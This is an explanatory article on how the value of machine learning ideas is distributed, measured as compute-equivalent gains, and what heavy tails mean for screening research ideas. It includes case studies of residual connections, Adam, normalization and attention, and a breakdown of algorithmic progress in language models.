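# The heavy-tailed value of machine learning ideas and what it means for screening research

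## What is a machine learning idea worth, and what is a heavy tail?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that builds models from neural networks with many layers. Histories of the field tend to focus on a few innovations. Residual connections add a layer's input back to its output. The Adam optimizer sets a separate step size for each parameter of a model. Normalization layers rescale the numbers passed between layers, and attention lets a model weigh every part of its input while it processes any one part. Many researchers go further and claim that a few such innovations account for most of the field's progress, while the far larger number of other published changes account for very little. For example, a recent newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a "small handful" of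 changes.

Research groups usually have more ideas than they have compute to test at full size, so they run small tests first, drop most of the ideas and use the remaining compute on the rest. This strict pruning does little harm if many ideas share the value about equally. But if a few ideas carry most of the value, dropping one of them by mistake may lose more than the group saves by rejecting hundreds of failures quickly. How strictly a group should prune therefore depends on how value is distributed across ideas, and so on how researchers measure value.

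### Measuring an idea in compute

An idea is a specific proposed change to how researchers build or train a model. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit data. The loss measures the errors in the model's predictions, so lower is better. The baseline is the model or recipe without the idea, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score.

Raw scores make poor units for an idea's value because they are hard to compare across tasks. For example, it is hard to say whether 10% higher accuracy on a mathematics test is a bigger step than 10% lower perplexity (a measure computed from the loss) in language modelling. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, faced this problem when they compared techniques that improve a model after its main training run. They converted every improvement into training compute,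 the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. Suppose a baseline model uses compute C, and a second model that uses the same compute plus the idea performs better. The researcher estimates C′, the compute that the baseline would need to match the second model without the idea. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2× means that the idea halves the compute needed for a given result. Both models have to make the best use of their compute, because a badly tuned baseline inflates the ratio.

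Gains of this kind multiply. If one idea halves the compute needed to reach a given loss and a second, independent idea halves it again, together they cut it to a quarter, a 4× gain. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which makes it easier to see how much each idea contributed to the total. The log gain of an idea is the natural logarithm of its compute-equivalent gain. A 2× gain has a log gain of 0.69, and two of them sum to 1.39, the logarithm of 4. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, an idea with a constant gain shifts the whole curve left by its log gain.

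The sum is exact only for independent ideas, and real ones interfere with each other. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reverted four components of a small modern language model to older versions. The separate estimates for the four multiplied to 3.55×, but when the team reverted all four at once, the measured difference was only 1.33×. In log gains, the measured total is 0.29, while adding the separate estimates gives 1.27, so adding up individually measured gains can overstate the joint gain several times over.

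A compute-equivalent gain also depends on what the researcher measures and which model they compare against. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900× on tests of instruction following for InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning a model on human examples and preferences, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each input. The series' gain stays at about 2× at every size when the reference is an otherwise similar model without that design, but rises by about 63% a year when the reference is the LSTM, an older type of network. They therefore define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and treat any single figure as the value of that function at one point.

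This measure barely captures the value of some useful ideas. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that changes to models mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing the failures that stop big training runs. The gain from such an idea is modest at small scale and undefined at large scale, where the baseline would have diverged.

### Heavy tails

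Some quantities, such as human height, stay close to a typical value. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest, while the largest US city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. City sizes have a heavy tail, which means very large values are rare but common enough to account for much of the total.

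The standard mathematical model is the Pareto distribution, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto and his work on wealth. It has a minimum value x_min, and above that minimum

P(value above x) = (x_min / x)^α.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 1.5, a value ten times larger is about 32 times rarer, and at α = 3 it is 1,000 times rarer. Newman states his exponents for the probability density, so they are one larger than the tail index. Subtracting one from his estimates gives a tail index of about 1.3 for the populations of US cities and about 2.0 for citations to scientific papers.

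The tail index fixes how much of the total the largest values hold. To belong to the top fraction p, a value has to exceed x_min · p^(−1/α). For α above 1, the values above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold, and all values together average α/(α − 1) times x_min. The top fraction p therefore holds a share of

p · p^(−1/α) = p^(1 − 1/α)

of the total. For the top 1% at α = 1.5, the exponent is one third, and 0.01 to the power of one third is about 0.22. At α = 3 the exponent is two thirds and the share falls to about 5%. The familiar rule that 20% of a population holds 80% of the wealth corresponds to a tail index of about 1.16, by a formula in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025).

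| Tail index α | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 20% | Growth of the expected largest value with 100 times as many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% | about 53-fold |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% | about 22-fold |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 10-fold |
| 3 | 5% | 34% | about 5-fold |

The last column follows from Newman's result that the expected largest of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/α) when n is large. It is the most relevant column to research practice because it shows what a group gains by trying more ideas. With a heavy tail, the best idea found keeps getting much better as the group tries more.

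The tail index α also determines which averages are finite. The m-th moment of a distribution, the average of the m-th power of its values, is finite only if m is smaller than α, so the mean needs α above 1 and the variance needs α above 2. At α = 1.5 the mean is finite (three times x_min) but the variance is infinite. At α = 3 both are finite, though the third moment is not. For α of 1 or less there is no finite mean, the share formula fails, and the largest values make up nearly all of the total as the sample grows. Any actual sample still has a finite average, as Newman points out, but that average can vary enormously from one sample to the next. Even when the mean is finite, if the variance is infinite, a group that has tested fifty ideas may badly underestimate the average value of its ideas because it has not yet had a very large success.

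The main alternative to the Pareto is the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows the bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply. All its moments are finite, and it has a characteristic scale, which the Pareto lacks. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the Pareto density is a straight line and the lognormal density is a parabola, as *Effects of network topology on wealth distributions* (2007) describes. Over a short range the two are hard to tell apart. A lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.54 gives its top 1% the same 22% share as a Pareto with α = 1.5, but the top one in 10,000 holds about 1.5% of the total under the lognormal and 4.6% under the Pareto. A few hundred ideas will rarely provide enough data to choose between them. A common definition of a heavy tail is one that falls more slowly than an exponential curve, which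 includes the lognormal, but stricter definitions require infinite variance, which excludes it.

Changing the unit can remove a heavy tail. If compute-equivalent gains follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 1×, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is not heavy. At α = 1.5, the top 1% of ideas would hold 22% of the sum of the gains but only about 6% of the sum of the log gains, so a claim about the top ideas' share of the value means little without a unit. Log gains are better for dividing credit for past progress, because successive gains multiply and their logs therefore add. A group deciding what to test may care more about the gain itself, because a 10× idea is equivalent to having ten times the compute.

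### Screening and its two errors

Screening means using a quick test or judgement to decide which ideas get a larger test. Typically, a research group trains a small model for a short time with and without the idea. Winners are ideas whose true value exceeds the resources needed to test and adopt them, and the rest are duds. Screening can produce two kinds of error. A false negative is a winner that the group discards, and a false positive is an idea that passes the test but brings no real gain.

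Suppose a group has 1,000 ideas, 10 of which are winners, and its screen passes 80% of the winners and 10% of the duds. These invented numbers illustrate how the errors add up.

| | Passes the screen | Fails the screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner** | 8 correctly kept | 2 false negatives |
| **Dud** | 99 false positives | 891 correctly dropped |

A screen's sensitivity is the share of winners it lets through, here 80%. This screen removes nine duds in ten, but only 8 of the 107 surviving ideas are winners, so the group will run most of its second round of tests on duds. It can tighten the threshold to save that compute, but this will produce more false negatives. Companies that test changes to their products face the same trade-off, and their returns are also skewed.

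False positives are also easier to notice than false negatives. The group discovers a false positive when the larger test fails, and it knows what it spent. It normally doesn't discover a false negative, because nobody runs the larger test on an idea that the group has dropped. Sensitivity is an incomplete measure because it counts all winners equally, whatever their value. If one winner in ten carries half of the total value, a screen that misses it and passes the other nine has a sensitivity of 90% but loses half of the value.

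### Ideas adopted and ideas tried

The claim that a few ideas brought most of the progress is about ideas that the field adopted. Screening deals with all the ideas that someone might try, including the many that will fail. The value of these ideas has its own distribution, which people often confuse with that of adopted ideas.

Most of the available evidence covers adopted ideas. *Deep Learning ideas that have stood the test of time* lists ideas that have lasted, as its title implies. Gundlach and colleagues measured components in wide use and found that a handful accounted for most of the total gain. Neither source covers the ideas that researchers tried and abandoned.

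Value can be highly concentrated without a heavy tail. If the 10 winners among the 1,000 ideas above all bring the same gain and the rest bring nothing, the top 1% of ideas hold all of the value, but there is no rare, much larger winner to miss. Worthless ideas also raise the concentration of Pareto-distributed values without changing the tail. If only one idea in ten has any value, and those values follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the top 1% of all ideas hold about 46% of the total, compared with 22% if every idea's value follows that distribution.

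Besides an idea's value, adoption depends on who had the compute to run a convincing test, whether the idea suited the hardware of its day, and whether small-scale tests rejected it, as they may have done to some large winners. Adopted ideas are therefore not necessarily a fair guide to the rest. They would be if the value of all ideas followed a Pareto distribution and the field adopted exactly those above some threshold, because the adopted ideas would then follow a Pareto distribution with the same tail index.

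It is also unclear how much of the credit for progress belongs to ideas. *Nature of progress in deep learning*, a post on the Progress Forum, discusses AlexNet, the neural network behind a leap in image recognition in 2012. Its architecture and training algorithm would have been familiar to Yann LeCun in 1989, and the post gives much of the credit to the engineers who made chips faster and cheaper. A different objection, from *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), is that major advances often emerge from chains of small, conceptually clear steps, so a culture that filters out small steps may discard what later work would have built on. An early step in such a chain could have a compute-equivalent gain close to 1× and still be worth a great deal because later ideas depend on it.

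## What did residual connections, Adam, normalization and attention each contribute?

The papers that introduced these four ideas appeared between September 2014 and December 2015. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, combined all four in 2017. Researchers have since tried to remove or replace each one, and their results give some evidence of how much the field depends on it.

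### Residual connections

By 2015 researchers could train image-recognition networks of about thirty layers, and deeper networks generally did better. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described a limit to this trend called degradation, in which accuracy levelled off and then fell as networks got deeper. Overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones, could not explain this, because the deeper networks also did worse on the training examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one.

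If training always found the best available solution, this would not happen. Suppose someone takes a trained 20-layer network and adds 36 layers that copy their input unchanged. The result has 56 layers and the same error as before, so a 56-layer network at least as good as the 20-layer one must exist. He and colleagues suspected that training struggles to make a stack of nonlinear layers copy its input, so they redesigned the layers to make copying easy. If H(x) is the function that a block of layers should compute, the block learns only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, and a shortcut adds the input back:

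y = F(x) + x.

With the shortcut, a block whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. The shortcut adds no parameters and almost no computation, so the team could compare plain and residual networks that were closely matched in both. They trained the networks on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, which are divided into 1,000 classes, and measured how often the network's top-ranked class was wrong.

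| Depth | Error of the plain network | Error of the residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers the shortcut barely changed the final error, although the residual network learned faster early on. At 34 layers it cut the error by 3.5 percentage points, and the plain network still showed degradation when the team trained it three times as long. The benefit was larger still at 110 layers on CIFAR-10, where the plain network had an error above 60% and the residual network reached 6.43%. The team also trained a 1,202-layer residual network to a training error below 0.1%, but it did worse than the 110-layer one on new images.

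Researchers still disagree about why the shortcut works. A common explanation is that it stops gradients from vanishing. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with a parameter, and training uses it to adjust that parameter. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted this explanation because their networks without shortcuts also had batch normalization and gradients of a healthy size. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists three later accounts. The first is that the shortcut makes it easier for a layer to stay close to the identity function. The second treats the network as an ensemble of paths of different lengths, in which the short paths carry the gradient. The third treats a very deep residual network as a step-by-step approximation to a differential equation.

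A standard Transformer trains badly without its residual connections. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), the training loss of such a model stopped falling at around 7.5. Changes to the attention layers made it trainable, but it then needed about five times as many steps to match a normal Transformer. According to *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025), vision Transformers fail to train without the residual connection around attention but perform only slightly worse without the one around the feed-forward layers.

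These experiments probably overstate the value of the shortcut. As *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) explains, the usual random starting weights are designed for a model whose shortcut carries most of the signal early in training, so removing the shortcut also makes the starting weights unsuitable. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues changed the rest of the recipe to suit a network without shortcuts. They used orthogonal starting weights, which preserve the length of vectors passing through them, together with a newer type of optimizer and an attention setting that depends on depth. This let them train 24-layer Transformers without residual connections, where an earlier recipe had struggled beyond 12 layers. The models did slightly worse at full precision, but lost much less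 accuracy when the team stored the models' numbers in very few bits.

Developers of the largest models have instead made the residual path more elaborate. In a standard network, the input to layer l is the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier layers, each with a weight of one. As this sum grows, each layer's share of it shrinks, which the team behind the Kimi models calls dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Hyper-connections address this by replacing the single running sum with several parallel streams X, usually four:

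X_(l+1) = B·X_l + C·F(A·X_l).

Here A combines the streams into an input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output across the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. The model learns all three. B can destabilize training because a signal that crosses many layers is multiplied by many B matrices, and nothing keeps their product from growing. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that hyper-connections in a model with 27 billion parameters amplified signals by up to 3,000 times, and that the loss surged about 12,000 steps into training.

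Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) solve this by forcing the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one. The product of such matrices has the same property, so the signal cannot grow without limit however deep the network is. In practice the matrices satisfy the constraint only approximately, and the largest amplification was about 1.6. With a single stream, B can only be the number 1, which is the ordinary residual connection. At 27 billion parameters, mHC lowered the final loss by 0.021 and raised the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 43.8 to 51.0. It added 6.7% to training time.

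Attention Residuals, from the Kimi team, replace the fixed sum of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted average whose weights depend on the content of those outputs. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to several streams and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each design.

| Residual path | Compute-equivalent gain over standard residuals | Log gain | Largest use that Qin and colleagues report |
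|---|---|---|---|
| mHC | 1.30× | 0.26 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Attention Residuals | 1.35× | 0.30 | Kimi K3 |
| Multi-Stream Attention Residuals | 1.58× | 0.46 | their own test model with 28 billion parameters |

Qin and colleagues invented the method that came out best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. But developers have adopted the other two at very large scale, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes another language model that uses a modified form of mHC. These gains come from improving the residual connection, so they do not measure what the original idea was worth. Xie and colleagues attribute the stability of mHC to restoring a path that hyper-connections had lost, along which the signal passes through the network without being amplified or cancelled.

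### Adam

The simplest way to train a network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm computes the gradient g on a small batch of examples and moves every parameter θ against it:

θ ← θ − η·g.

The learning rate η is the same for all parameters. This causes trouble when gradients differ greatly in size, because a rate that suits one parameter will be far too large or too small for another. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an algorithm that adapts the step for each parameter. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

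m_t = β₁·m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)·g_t

v_t = β₂·v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)·g_t².

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the first steps. To correct this, Adam divides m_t by 1 − β₁^t and v_t by 1 − β₂^t, which gives m̂_t and v̂_t. The update is then

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − η·m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all the gradients of one parameter become 100 times larger, m̂ and √v̂ both grow 100-fold and the step hardly changes. If the gradient keeps the same sign and size, the ratio is close to 1 and the parameter moves by about η. If the sign keeps flipping, m̂ stays near zero and the parameter barely moves. *Applying Deep Learning to Calibrate Stochastic Volatility Models* (2023), a finance paper that describes Adam as a common default, gives 0.9 and 0.999 as the usual values of β₁ and β₂.

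Kingma and Ba's main claims were that Adam needs little memory and little tuning, and that it compared well with other methods in their experiments. They also proved a bound on how quickly it converges in a simplified setting. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) reports that until about 2018 many researchers still preferred SGD with momentum, a version that also averages past gradients, because it gave better accuracy on unseen data. This changed with transformer language models, because researchers reported that SGD could not train them at all.

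Srećković and colleagues then looked for conditions where SGD does work for such models. They trained a Transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), tuning SGD and Adam at batch sizes of 64, 256 and 1,024 text sequences. Adam gave similar results at every batch size. SGD with momentum could match it with small batches, but fell further behind as the batches grew. The small-batch result also held in larger models. With a batch of 16 sequences and 850,000 steps, SGD beat Adam on a model with one billion parameters.

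Large training runs cannot use such settings, though, because developers divide each batch among thousands of chips to finish in reasonable time, and a batch of 16 sequences would leave most of those chips idle. When Srećković and colleagues held the number of tokens fixed, SGD only got worse as they enlarged the batch, while Adam improved up to a point. Adam therefore seems to contribute mainly by letting developers use parallel hardware. This could also explain why Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of less than 2× from the choice of optimizer in small Transformers, and found that the gap between Adam and SGD stayed about constant as compute grew. A gap that depends on batch size would look constant in an experiment that kept batches similar, but it would widen in practice if larger runs used larger batches.

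The experiments are also evidence against one popular explanation of Adam's advantage, that it handles noisy gradients better. SGD does best with small batches, even though they produce noisier gradients. Srećković and colleagues cite another result suggesting that most parameters do not need Adam's separate step sizes. A different team used separate step sizes only for the normalization layers and the final layer, and this closed most of the gap to full Adam.

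Muon, an optimizer from 2024, is used for the large weight matrices that hold most of a model's parameters. It averages past gradients, as SGD with momentum does, then transforms the resulting matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be written as U·S·Vᵀ, where U and V describe directions and S holds the strength of each direction. In the idealised version that Ji and colleagues analyse, the update uses U·Vᵀ, which gives every direction equal strength. Muon uses less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average instead of two.

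DeepSeek used Muon to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Muon sped up convergence and made training more stable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a further improvement from applying Muon separately to each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer), and says the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 also found this version better. These claims are qualitative, so they don't give a compute-equivalent gain that can be compared with Adam's. Muon also hasn't fully replaced Adam, as Srećković and colleagues note that most implementations of Muon still use a version of Adam for the normalization layers, the vectors that represent tokens, and the output layer.

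### Normalization

Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Without some control, their size can change drastically with depth. Ji and colleagues show this with a simple model of how variance spreads. Without residual connections, each layer multiplies the variance of the activations by some factor c below 1. With them, each layer adds c times the variance it receives to that variance, so the factor is 1 + c. If c is 0.5, the variance after 24 layers has shrunk about 17-million-fold without residual connections and grown about 17,000-fold with them.

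*Batch Normalization* (2015), by Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, started from a related problem. During training, every change to the early layers alters the distribution of activations that the later layers receive, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift. Their method rescales each activation x using its mean μ and variance σ² over the examples in the current batch:

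y = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

The model learns the scale γ and offset β, so it can still use whatever values work best. Adding batch normalization to the best ImageNet network of the time let it reach the same accuracy in 7% of the training steps.

Batch normalization makes the output for one example depend on the other examples in the batch. It cannot work with a batch of one, as *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out, and the batch averages may not represent the data as a whole. Layer normalization avoids both problems by computing μ and σ² over the channels of a single input, that is, over the different numbers that describe it at one layer. RMS normalization is simpler still. It leaves out the mean and divides by the root mean square:

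y = γ·x/√(mean of x² + ε).

*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) names these two as the most widely used normalization layers today, especially in Transformers.

Ioffe and Szegedy's 14-fold speed-up is much larger than the gain of less than 2× that Gundlach and colleagues measured for normalization in small Transformers, but the two figures come from different networks and different comparisons. Ioffe and Szegedy added normalization to a network that had none. Gundlach and colleagues changed the type and position of the normalization layers when they rebuilt an early Transformer recipe, but that recipe also had normalization. Their result is therefore better evidence about later refinements to normalization than about the value of having it at all.

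For years most researchers considered some form of normalization indispensable. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) challenged this with Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

DyT(x) = γ·tanh(α·x) + β.

The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1, so it keeps moderate values almost proportional and squeezes extreme ones. DyT applies it to each number separately and computes no averages. The design came from the observation that, in trained Transformers, plotting a normalization layer's outputs against its inputs often gives a tanh-like curve, particularly in the deeper layers. According to *SCALAR* (2025), Transformers with DyT match or even beat their normalized counterparts, which suggests that the main benefit of normalization in these models may be squeezing extreme values.

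*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) ran a large search for better functions of this kind. The best was Derf, erf(α·x + s), where erf is a rescaled cumulative bell curve with a similar S shape. Derf outperformed layer normalization, RMS normalization and DyT in image recognition, image generation, speech and DNA modelling. The improvement seems to come mostly from generalizing better to new data, rather than from fitting the training data more closely.

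Large language models have so far kept normalization. *DeepSeek-V4*, *Motif 3* and Qin and colleagues all describe models that use RMS normalization, even inside their redesigned residual paths. Normalization takes little compute compared with the rest of the network, so a developer gains little by removing it and risks an unstable run. DyT and Derf also limit extreme values, which is part of what normalization does, so they show that a network can work without computing averages but not without any control over its activations.

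### Attention

Attention began as a fix for machine translation systems built from two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state as they go. The first network compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and the second generated the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. They let the second network draw on every source word, with weights recomputed before each word of the translation. Their system translated English to French about as well as the best phrase-based system, which was the established method at the time.

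Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. Each layer of their Transformer computes three vectors for every token. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key what it can be matched on, and the value the information it passes on. With these vectors as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

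Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d)·V.

The product Q·Kᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each token's output is the weighted average of all the values. On English-to-German translation, the Transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was over 2 points above the previous best. It also set a single-model record of 41.8 on English to French after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs, a small fraction of the computation used to train earlier leading systems. Much of this speed came from processing all the words of a training sentence at once, whereas a recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next.

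Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress they account for to the change from LSTMs to Transformers. The Transformer also brought residual connections and layer normalization into language modelling, so the measured gain is for the whole architecture, not attention alone.

The main weakness of attention is its cost on long texts. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about a million scores per attention calculation, and one of a million tokens needs about a trillion. The model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it writes, and this store, the KV cache, grows with every token. Linear attention avoids the growth by leaving out the softmax. Without it, the output for token t is the sum of v_i·(k_i·q_t) over all tokens i up to t, and the query can move outside the sum. The layer then needs only a running matrix:

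S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t·k_tᵀ, with output S_t·q_t.

S stays the same size however long the text becomes, but the layer has to fit everything it has processed into that one matrix. The same kind of bottleneck led Bahdanau and colleagues to attention.

Recent models therefore mix the two types. The designers of Kimi Delta Attention, a linear attention method with a controlled rate of forgetting, combine three such layers with one layer of full attention. *Complex KDA* (2026) compared recurrent and hybrid models of this family with standard Transformers and fitted curves of loss against scale. The new designs performed better, but their advantage shrank when small models were trained on far more data than is optimal for their size. The fitted exponents, which describe how fast loss falls with scale, did not clearly show this decline, so it is uncertain how the designs would compare in much larger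 runs.

DeepSeek-V4 keeps attention but reduces the computation and memory it takes. It merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, and some of its layers also attend to only a selection of these entries. At a length of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27% of the computation per generated token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. These savings come when people use the model, so a compute-equivalent gain would not capture most of them.

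### Realised and counterfactual value

Several of these ideas made it possible to train networks that otherwise would not train, and the residual connection is the clearest case. If the baseline is a standard Transformer with its residual connections removed, the compute-equivalent gain is undefined, because no amount of compute brings that model to the same loss. The gain is roughly 5× against the modified Transformer of 2023, if each step takes the same compute. It may be close to 1× against the recipe of Ji and colleagues, since the two models differ only slightly at full precision. A study of whether the values of ideas have a heavy tail could therefore place the residual connection near the bottom of the distribution or at its extreme top, depending on the baseline.

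The rule that a baseline should make the best use of its compute helps somewhat. In 2015, a researcher without residual connections would have built a network shallower than 110 layers and used the compute for something else, such as making it wider. The gain over this baseline is finite, but it depends on which alternatives the researcher knew about, and therefore on the date.

An idea's value can therefore mean two things. Its realised value is how much it improves the models that use it, compared with the same models without it. Its counterfactual value is what the field would have lost if nobody had proposed it. Suppose an idea brings a gain of 10×, and a substitute that someone would have found anyway brings 8×. The realised log gain is ln(10) = 2.30, and the counterfactual log gain is ln(10/8) = 0.22, or a gain of 1.25×. If the substitute would have arrived three years later, the field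 would have lost the full 10× for those three years and 1.25× after that.

Ideas that different groups had at nearly the same time are the best evidence for a gap between the two. He and colleagues describe highway networks as concurrent work. These networks also had shortcuts around their layers, but with learned gates that could open and close the shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, a 19-layer highway network had an error of 7.54% and a 32-layer residual network had 7.51%, though the highway network needed five times as many parameters. Highway networks had not shown any benefit from depths above 100 layers. Even so, if He and colleagues had never published, other researchers would have had most of the idea and might soon have tried it without the gates.

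Substitutes that appeared later are weaker evidence, because they all drew on what researchers had learned from the originals, and the field might not have found them otherwise. DyT imitates the curve that layer normalization produces, and the constraint in mHC is meant to restore a property of ordinary residual connections. Attention Residuals combine two of the original four ideas. The residual-free Transformers of 2026 rely on optimizers that did not exist in 2015, and their designers could compare them with ten years of residual networks.

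The gap probably also differs among the four. The residual connection had a close rival in the year it appeared, so its counterfactual value may have been far below its realised value. For attention, the two values may be close. After almost a decade of work on alternatives that need less compute, the Kimi design still uses full attention in one layer in four, and DeepSeek-V4 still uses attention in compressed form.

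## How much of measured progress comes from the few largest ideas?

To measure how concentrated progress is, researchers have to put many ideas on one scale and compare the largest with the total. Measuring four famous ideas one by one is not enough, because concentration also depends on everything else that researchers adopted. Gundlach and colleagues attempted such a comparison for language models. In the latest version of their paper, the change from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for about 72% of the gain they could reconstruct up to 2023.

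### Reverting one component at a time

The team began with ablations, which remove or revert one component to measure its contribution. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with a modern recipe, then replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, retuning the learning rate each time. For each variant, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss all the variants could reach.

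| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87× | 0.63 |
| AdamW, a common variant of Adam, instead of SGD | 1.67× | 0.51 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× | 0.36 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the nonlinear function in each block | 1.17× | 0.16 |
| RMS normalization instead of layer normalization | 1.09× | 0.09 |
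| Cosine learning-rate schedule instead of older schedules | below 1.05× | below 0.05 |

All six gains are below 2×, and the two largest make up nearly two thirds of the summed log gains. Gundlach and colleagues call the distribution highly skewed. That is a fair description of these six gains, but six are too few to show whether the underlying distribution has a heavy tail.

The gains from individual changes also overlap. Multiplied together, along with the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early Transformer, they predict a 21.7× gain, but the modern Transformer's measured gain over the LSTM was only 7.9×. The natural log of the gain is 3.08 predicted and 2.07 measured, so adding up the separate results overstates the total log gain by about half. Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the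 other parts no longer suit it. An engineer who tested old parts this way would give each modern part too much credit.

The overlap among the newer components is less certain. The joint gain of 1.33× for four of them comes from curves the team fitted to runs of many sizes. Individual training runs gave a joint gain of 2.7×, much closer to 3.55×, the product of the four separate gains. When measured from individual runs, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM fell to 5.9×.

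### From 8× to 3,360×

These gains are tiny compared with earlier estimates of total progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to results from about 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation, and they found no gain of even 10,000× in their data.

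Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes whose gains depend on scale. The first is the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which helps more at larger amounts of compute. They trained both types of network at a range of small sizes, fitted a curve of loss against compute to each type, and extrapolated the curves to the compute budgets of leading models in 2023.

The second change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Scaling rules that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured larger models. Under these rules, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues used a published formula for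 loss to calculate the gain from this change, without training new models.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain by 2023 | Log gain | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6× | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 8.1 | 100% |

The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930× by 2023 and 21,400× by 2025, and attributed 91% of the 2025 total to the two scale-dependent changes. The revision lowers the 2023 total to 3,360× and the share to 88%, so the share barely changed although the total roughly halved. The 22,000× figure from Ho and colleagues is now about 6.5 times the paper's 2023 total, up from about 3 times.

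The shares have to be calculated in logs because the factors multiply. If each change were instead credited with the amount it added to the total, its share would depend on the order of the changes. In historical order, the Transformer raises the total from 1 to 352, rebalancing raises it to about 1,300, and the small improvements at the end raise it to about 3,390 (the factors are rounded). The Transformer then gets 10% of the credit and the small improvements get 62%. In reverse order, the Transformer gets 99.7%. In logs, the Transformer's share is 72% in either order, as long as each factor stays the same whichever changes came before it.

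This accounting attributes none of the progress to Adam and very little to normalization. Every model in the scaling comparison uses AdamW, including the LSTM, so the baseline already includes the optimizer's benefit. The early Transformer has layer normalization and residual connections, so their contribution is part of the 352×, and Gundlach and colleagues never tested a Transformer without residual connections. The model in the ablations has only about four layers, so it has little need for methods that keep deep networks stable. They acknowledge that some components, including RMS normalization, improve stability much more than they reduce compute.

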